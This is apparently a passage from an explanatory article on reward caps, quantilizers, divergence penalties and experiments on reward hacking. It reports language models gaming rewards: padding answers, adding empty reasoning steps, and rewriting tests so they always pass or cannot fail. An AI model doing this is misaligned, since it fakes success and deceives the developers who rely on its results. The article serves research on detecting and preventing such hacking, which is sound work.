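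They also proved that if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, choosing at random among outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold, as a quantilizer does, becomes no better on average than sampling from the base distribution as the threshold rises. A high cap can therefore be worse than a low one, even with safe tie-breaking. Suppose 100 actions in 10,000 are excellent and score 10, while a single hack scores a million. With a cap of 10, a random choice among the tied actions is excellent 100 times out of 101, but with a cap of 1,000, only the hack reaches the cap, so it is always chosen.

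It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They conclude that heavy tails probably don't explain the reward hacking that others have seen in RLHF, and suggest that the cause is errors that depend on true utility. They also warn that a cap can distort the goal. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

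A different penalty could do part of what a cap does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to a reward model, even when true rewards are bounded. They use the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of π(x)/π₀(x) instead of its logarithm. With half of this divergence as the penalty, one can show that no output becomes more than 1 + c/β times as likely as it was under π₀. When c/β is 5, this limit is 6, compared with 148 under the KL penalty. The same β may not be equally strict under both penalties, but the new limit grows only linearly with the cap.

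Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. As the order approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any probability has risen, which a quantilizer limits to log(1/q). In the example of the million-point rewards, the divergence is 0.00015 at order 1, 4.6 at order 2 and 16 at infinite order, so a higher-order penalty would be much larger than the KL penalty for the same change. In their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, higher orders kept the proxy reward closer to the intended one than KL did.

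### Objections to quantilizers

All these guarantees are relative to the base distribution, which must itself be safe. Designers usually learn it from data, and a learned imitator may assign some probability to actions that people would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that a KL penalty towards such an imitator can fail, because the agent can exploit odd possibilities that the imitator hasn't ruled out. If the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to something people would never do, a 1% quantilizer may do it as often as once in 10,000 tries. The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, which requires continuing human oversight.

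The guarantee also assumes that the proxy's mistakes are all in one direction. Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the proxy can underestimate an action by only a limited amount. Without such a limit, large hidden benefits can offset large hidden harms in the base distribution. If half of people's actions do 1,000 units of unmeasured good and half do 1,000 units of unmeasured harm, the average is zero, but a 50% quantilizer might keep only the harmful half.

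Carey also tested quantilizers on human demonstrations of three games with flawed proxy rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers outperformed reinforcement learning in all three games. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 1%, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. In these tests, most of the benefit over reinforcement learning seems to have come from copying people.

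Repeated choices can weaken the guarantee further. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately and harm adds up over decisions, total harm still grows by at most a factor of 1/q. But some harms come from a combination of choices, such as a series of harmless-looking deliveries that together block every exit. An agent with q = 50% can make each choice twice as likely, so it can make a particular series of 20 choices about a million times as likely. The designer can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps.

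The same problem affects capped rewards with a KL penalty. Over 100 steps, a per-step cap of c allows a return of up to 100c, so the limit for a whole episode is exp(100c/β). A cap of C on the total return keeps the limit at exp(C/β) however long the episode lasts.

Another criticism is that a quantilizer resembles an optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. If we number plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q plans is in the top fraction q, so an optimizer can specify one with a number of roughly log₂(1/q) bits, or about 7 bits for q = 1% and 30 bits for q = one in a billion. Conversely, if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, a quantilizer with a small enough q does about as well as the best short plan. On this view, quantilizing is no more promising than restricting an AI's output, which many safety researchers already consider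 inadequate.

The argument shows that the two agents can achieve similar scores, but not that they are equally safe. An optimizer may choose a harmful short plan every time, while a quantilizer does so at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution. The comparison is more worrying for very small q, because if q and the base risk are both one in a million, the guarantee allows disaster with probability 1.

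Best-of-N sampling, a practical method close to this, draws N candidates from a model and takes the one with the highest score. It makes no candidate more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, but that helps little if scoring errors are common. If 2% of candidates have badly inflated scores, a sample of 75 contains at least one of them 78% of the time. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into actions, and found that best-of-N selected actions with overoptimistic scores more often as the sample grew. Choosing more randomly among 75 candidates helped only modestly.

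A quantilizer with a safe base distribution may also be unable to do what people want from advanced AI. As one reply to Altair points out, curing cancer would require doing something very unlikely under the distribution of ordinary human actions. A chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, might produce a cure, but it would be far outside the base distribution, and the simple guarantee would no longer apply.

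Finally, a quantilizer might build an agent that doesn't quantilize. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The base distribution offers the least protection when the AI imitates software engineers, who routinely write programs that maximize something.

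## What experiments with capped rewards have found

Researchers limited rewards to make training stable before Amodei and colleagues proposed caps as a safeguard. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on 49 Atari games. Some games award single points and others thousands, so the team clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which let them use one learning rate for all the games.

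Clipping rewards prevents an agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each is worth 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that an agent can learn different behaviour from clipped rewards than from the game's real scores. A per-step cap can therefore distort what an agent learns even when there is nothing to hack.

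### Ceilings on reward-model scores

Language models offer a more direct test, because their reward often comes from a reward model. Developers train this model on pairs of answers to score the better one higher. The scores have no natural maximum, and they can be badly wrong for answers unlike those in the training data.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* tested several ways of limiting reward-model scores. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on good answers and then trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their reward model picked the better answer in only about 70% of test pairs, so it made many errors that the language model could learn to exploit. A separate language model judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. If the reward-model score rises while this win rate falls,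 the model is hacking the reward.

Some runs replaced each score r with min(r, 5) or used another ceiling. Lower ceilings reduced hacking, and so did raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. The experiments also compared different reward formulas. The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts, adjusted for answer length. A model equal to the starting one would get 50%.

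| Reward used in training | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% |
| Standard deviations from the running mean | None | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | Move with the mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Min-max rescaling | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

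The most successful formula first centres the score by subtracting the score of a reference answer generated by the starting model. It then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. An answer that ties with the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 2 points more gets 0.88, and one that scores 5 points more gets 0.993. Going from 5 points to 10 adds less than 0.007, so an extreme score brings little extra reward.

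Clipping did no better than the raw score, and the model trained with it gave answers more than three times as long as the starting model's. The paper doesn't explain why, but the formula points to a possible reason. The cap rises with the hacked scores, so the model can always gain by pushing them a little higher. For example, if scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the cap is 3, but once hacking has raised the average to 8, the cap is about 9.

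Min-max rescaling also adjusts to the scores seen so far, but it weakens the incentive to raise the score as their range widens. If scores have ranged from −5 to 5, one extra point adds 0.1 to the reward. After a hack that scores 35, the range is four times as wide, so an extra point adds only 0.025. The rescaling seems to have delayed hacking rather than prevented it, because the win rate fell when training continued for a second pass through the data, whereas it stayed high with the centred sigmoid.

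A fixed limit on the reward isn't enough to prevent hacking. A sigmoid shifted to the right, which stays almost flat at first and then rises steeply, also keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but the model trained with it learned slowly at the start and hacked later. The position of the ceiling matters because the reward model is more reliable at some scores than at others. The reward model's implied probability that an answer beats the reference stayed close to the real win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, and became less reliable beyond that. With the centred sigmoid, the model can gain at most 0.2 more reward past that point.

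### Why large rewards disrupt learning

The 2016 argument for capping concerned gambles with a low probability of a high reward, but the hacks in this experiment were routine. The model stuffed its answers with impressive words, wrote at great length, or stayed on topic without answering the question. It lost almost every comparison with the starting model, so nearly all of its answers must have been bad.

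The guarantee from combining a cap with a KL penalty can't explain the result either. The penalty's weight in the main comparison was 0.005, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the theoretical limit allows an answer to become e^200 times as likely as before.

The researchers instead point to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. PPO makes an answer more likely if it earns more than the critic predicted. The critic learns by minimizing squared errors, so missing a reward by 100 counts 10,000 times as much as missing it by 1. Very large rewards can therefore make its predictions worse, which leads to overly aggressive changes in the policy. A reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, which makes it easier for the critic to predict.

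Further runs on another dataset support this account. Under A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic, the raw reward of Gemma2-2B rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell, as in ordinary hacking. Then the reward collapsed to 1.7 and the win rate to 40%. This collapse looks like a failure of learning, since a model that hacks successfully doesn't lose proxy reward. With the sigmoid, the win rate stayed near 74%.

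The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. But the critic can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B also hacked the reward under GRPO. Its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward, and ended near 62% with the sigmoid reward.

GRPO may also benefit less from capping because it already rescales rewards. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 1 and a hack scores 100. A cap of 2 reduces the hack's lead from 99 points to 1, but after rescaling, the hack is as far ahead as it would be without the cap. A cap changes the rescaled rewards only if it alters the relative gaps between answers or lowers the hack's reward to match the rest.

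Experiments in robot control give separate evidence that extreme values disrupt the critic. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a position and stay there. The reward included a penalty for the square of the robot's speed, and training failed when this penalty had a large weight. Capping the squared-speed term at 4 prevented the failure. In one run, the cap increased the time a two-link pendulum stayed upright from 0.018 to 5.72 seconds and reduced the critic's mean squared error from about 26 million to about 1,000.

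The cap in this study limits how much reward the robot can lose, not how much it can gain, and the robot wasn't hacking its reward. Removing the speed penalty altogether worked even better, at 6.87 seconds. The study supports the explanation about stability but provides little evidence on whether a cap stops an agent from cheating.

The best model saved during a run with the sigmoid was not much better than the best one from training on raw scores, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment could do almost as well without it. The sigmoid's main advantage is that it makes the timing less important. On Qwen3-4B, which showed no sustained hacking, the sigmoid brought no evident gain, and under GRPO the raw reward finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 84% against 81%. All these experiments used dialogue data.

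### Capping the total over many steps

The sigmoid limits a single score for a whole answer. When a reward model scores every step of a solution, the total can still grow with the number of steps, even if each score is capped. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The language model received a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, plus a score between 0 and 1 for each reasoning step.

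The model learned to add empty steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji. One solution reached a return of 146.42. The reward model couldn't reliably identify these steps as poor, and even a low score added to the total. A step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13, so 39 such steps would earn more than a correct answer.

A lower cap on each step would have made the problem worse. With a cap of 0.1, the empty step and a sound step that scores 0.97 would both earn 0.1. Gao and colleagues instead used two formulas that limit the total. The first, Clip, replaces a step's score r with

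r' = min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. If η is 0.9, the sound step earns 0 and the empty one loses 0.77. The total can never exceed 0, and padding a solution with low-scoring steps lowers it. The subtraction is essential, because min(r, η) alone would still pay for every extra step.

The second formula, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing, and the one before it keeps its full score. For a solution with K steps, the total is

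(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r₍K−2₎ − r₍K−1₎) + r₍K−1₎ = r₁.

When the rewards are added up, every score except the first cancels. If the first four of five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, they earn 0.1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9. A hundred more steps would leave the total at 0.9. The total can't exceed 1, so padding can never earn as much as the 5 for a correct answer. The model still learns from later steps because, for every step except the last, the rewards from that step onwards add up to its own score.

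The next table shows accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The first column of results is for the model's most likely answer, and the second is for answers sampled from its distribution. The figures for uncapped totals come from the first pass through the data because performance deteriorated in later passes.

| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 16.8% |
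| Correctness alone | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness and uncapped step totals | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correctness and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correctness and both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Limiting the total stopped the hack, as expected from the argument for a total cap. But most of the improvement came from undoing harm the step rewards had caused. Across six models, step rewards with both formulas raised the accuracy of sampled answers by only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points over rewarding correctness alone. A developer could have avoided this hack by dropping the step rewards, with little loss of accuracy.

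Other common fixes worked less well. Standardizing the step scores only postponed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. In tests on artificially padded solutions, dividing the reward by the number of steps or subtracting a fixed penalty for each step could still give the padded version a higher reward than the original.

In a later experiment, limiting individual rewards had almost no effect on accuracy. For *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar trained a reward model to score each token (a word or part of a word) by how much the reasoning resembled good demonstrations. They clipped these scores to several ranges, the narrowest being −1 to 1 and the widest −10 to 10. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was between 52% and 58% with clipping and 58% without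 it.

The method already averages scores over the length of the answer, so padding can't raise the reward simply by adding tokens, and it uses GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. These two features probably left little for clipping to correct. Clipping also couldn't correct a misleading signal. Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% on these problems when the reward model scored every token, compared with 85.8% when the reward model scored only the end of the answer.

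### Hacking under pass-or-fail rewards

Many coding and reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 if an answer passes a test and 0 if it fails. This reward is already capped at 1, so any hacking that persists under it is hacking a cap can't prevent. A model that fools the test gets as much reward as one that solves the problem.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small environment for measuring reward hacking. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another that contains the test, and it can edit both. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct expression, but also for changing the target or making the test always return "true". The only other reward is for correct formatting.

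Two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with this reward. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which cheated, before applying the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not hacked before, now did so on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples first, its hacking stayed near zero. A successful hack earned the same reward each time, so the examples determined which of the two equally rewarded strategies the model learned. But Llama 3.1-8B hardly hacked despite seeing the cheating examples.

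A hack may also earn more than an honest attempt because it succeeds more often. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems, giving a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. The models could rewrite the tests, so a hack and a correct solution both earned at most 3.5. But Phi-4-mini, when trained without access to the tests, solved only 15.2% of the problems in the final evaluation. At that rate, an honest attempt earns less than 1 on average, while a reliable hack earns 3.5, and the hack would still earn more on average under any cap above 0.5.

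With access to the tests, Phi-4-mini ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. Both models first rewrote the tests but left in checks that their own code failed. They then went back to solving problems honestly, earned little reward, and returned to hacking with tests that only printed a message and so couldn't fail. On easier problems, where honest solutions earned reward more often, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, although Llama-3.2-3B did.

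Wu and Tang also describe a "correct-reward cap", which limits how many correct solutions count in each training step rather than how much reward an answer can earn. Lower limits made the models return to hacking sooner. This again suggests that the models hack because honest reward is scarce, and capping the size of rewards does not make honest success more common.

Sometimes honest work can't earn the reward, so a cap doesn't remove the advantage of hacking. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave already-trained models tasks such as a programming problem with one incorrect test. A program can pass only by deliberately satisfying the wrong test, so the hack scores 1 and honest code scores 0. Lowering the maximum to 0.1 would still give the hack the higher score.

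One study compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in the reward more often, by 32% to 170%. The training data included mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, for which pass-or-fail rewards are common. But some of the models also learned from reward models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capped rewards.

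### Penalties and other measures

Where caps failed, lowering the reward only for hacks worked better. Khalifa and colleagues gave detected hacks a reward of 1 − p, with penalties p of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three penalties brought Qwen2.5-7B's hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better, which fits the arithmetic. Under the smallest penalty, a hack that always succeeds earns 0.75, so honest work earns a higher average reward only if the model solves over 75% of the problems. Under the largest penalty, the model only has to solve more than 25%.

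The penalties also let the model keep improving at the real task. Instructions not to tamper with the tests reduced hacking faster, but the stricter version of those instructions reduced correct solutions to zero. On HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, increasing the penalty reduced the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests from 38% to 15%.

A penalty requires a way to detect the hack. In *Countdown-Code*, every hack changes something that the model has no reason to edit, so comparing the files before and after reveals it. Removing the cheating examples from the training data gave the best results, and the model solved about 78% of problems correctly, but someone must first check the true answers in those examples.

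Wu and Tang looked for hacks in the model's internal activity. They took pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker wanted an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference in activity within the pairs to give each answer a shortcut score. If an answer scored z standard deviations above its group's average, they multiplied its reward by 1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)), where α sets the strength of the penalty.

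With α = 1, a hack one standard deviation above average still earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for honest code that compiles but fails. With α = 2, the same hack earns −1.62. Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2. A penalty based on another language model's judgement reduced the rate to 31.6%.

The simplest measure was to prevent the model from editing the tests during training. Phi-4-mini trained this way hacked only 2.5% of the time when it later had the chance. It solved 15.2% of the problems, compared with 12.0% under the stronger shortcut penalty.
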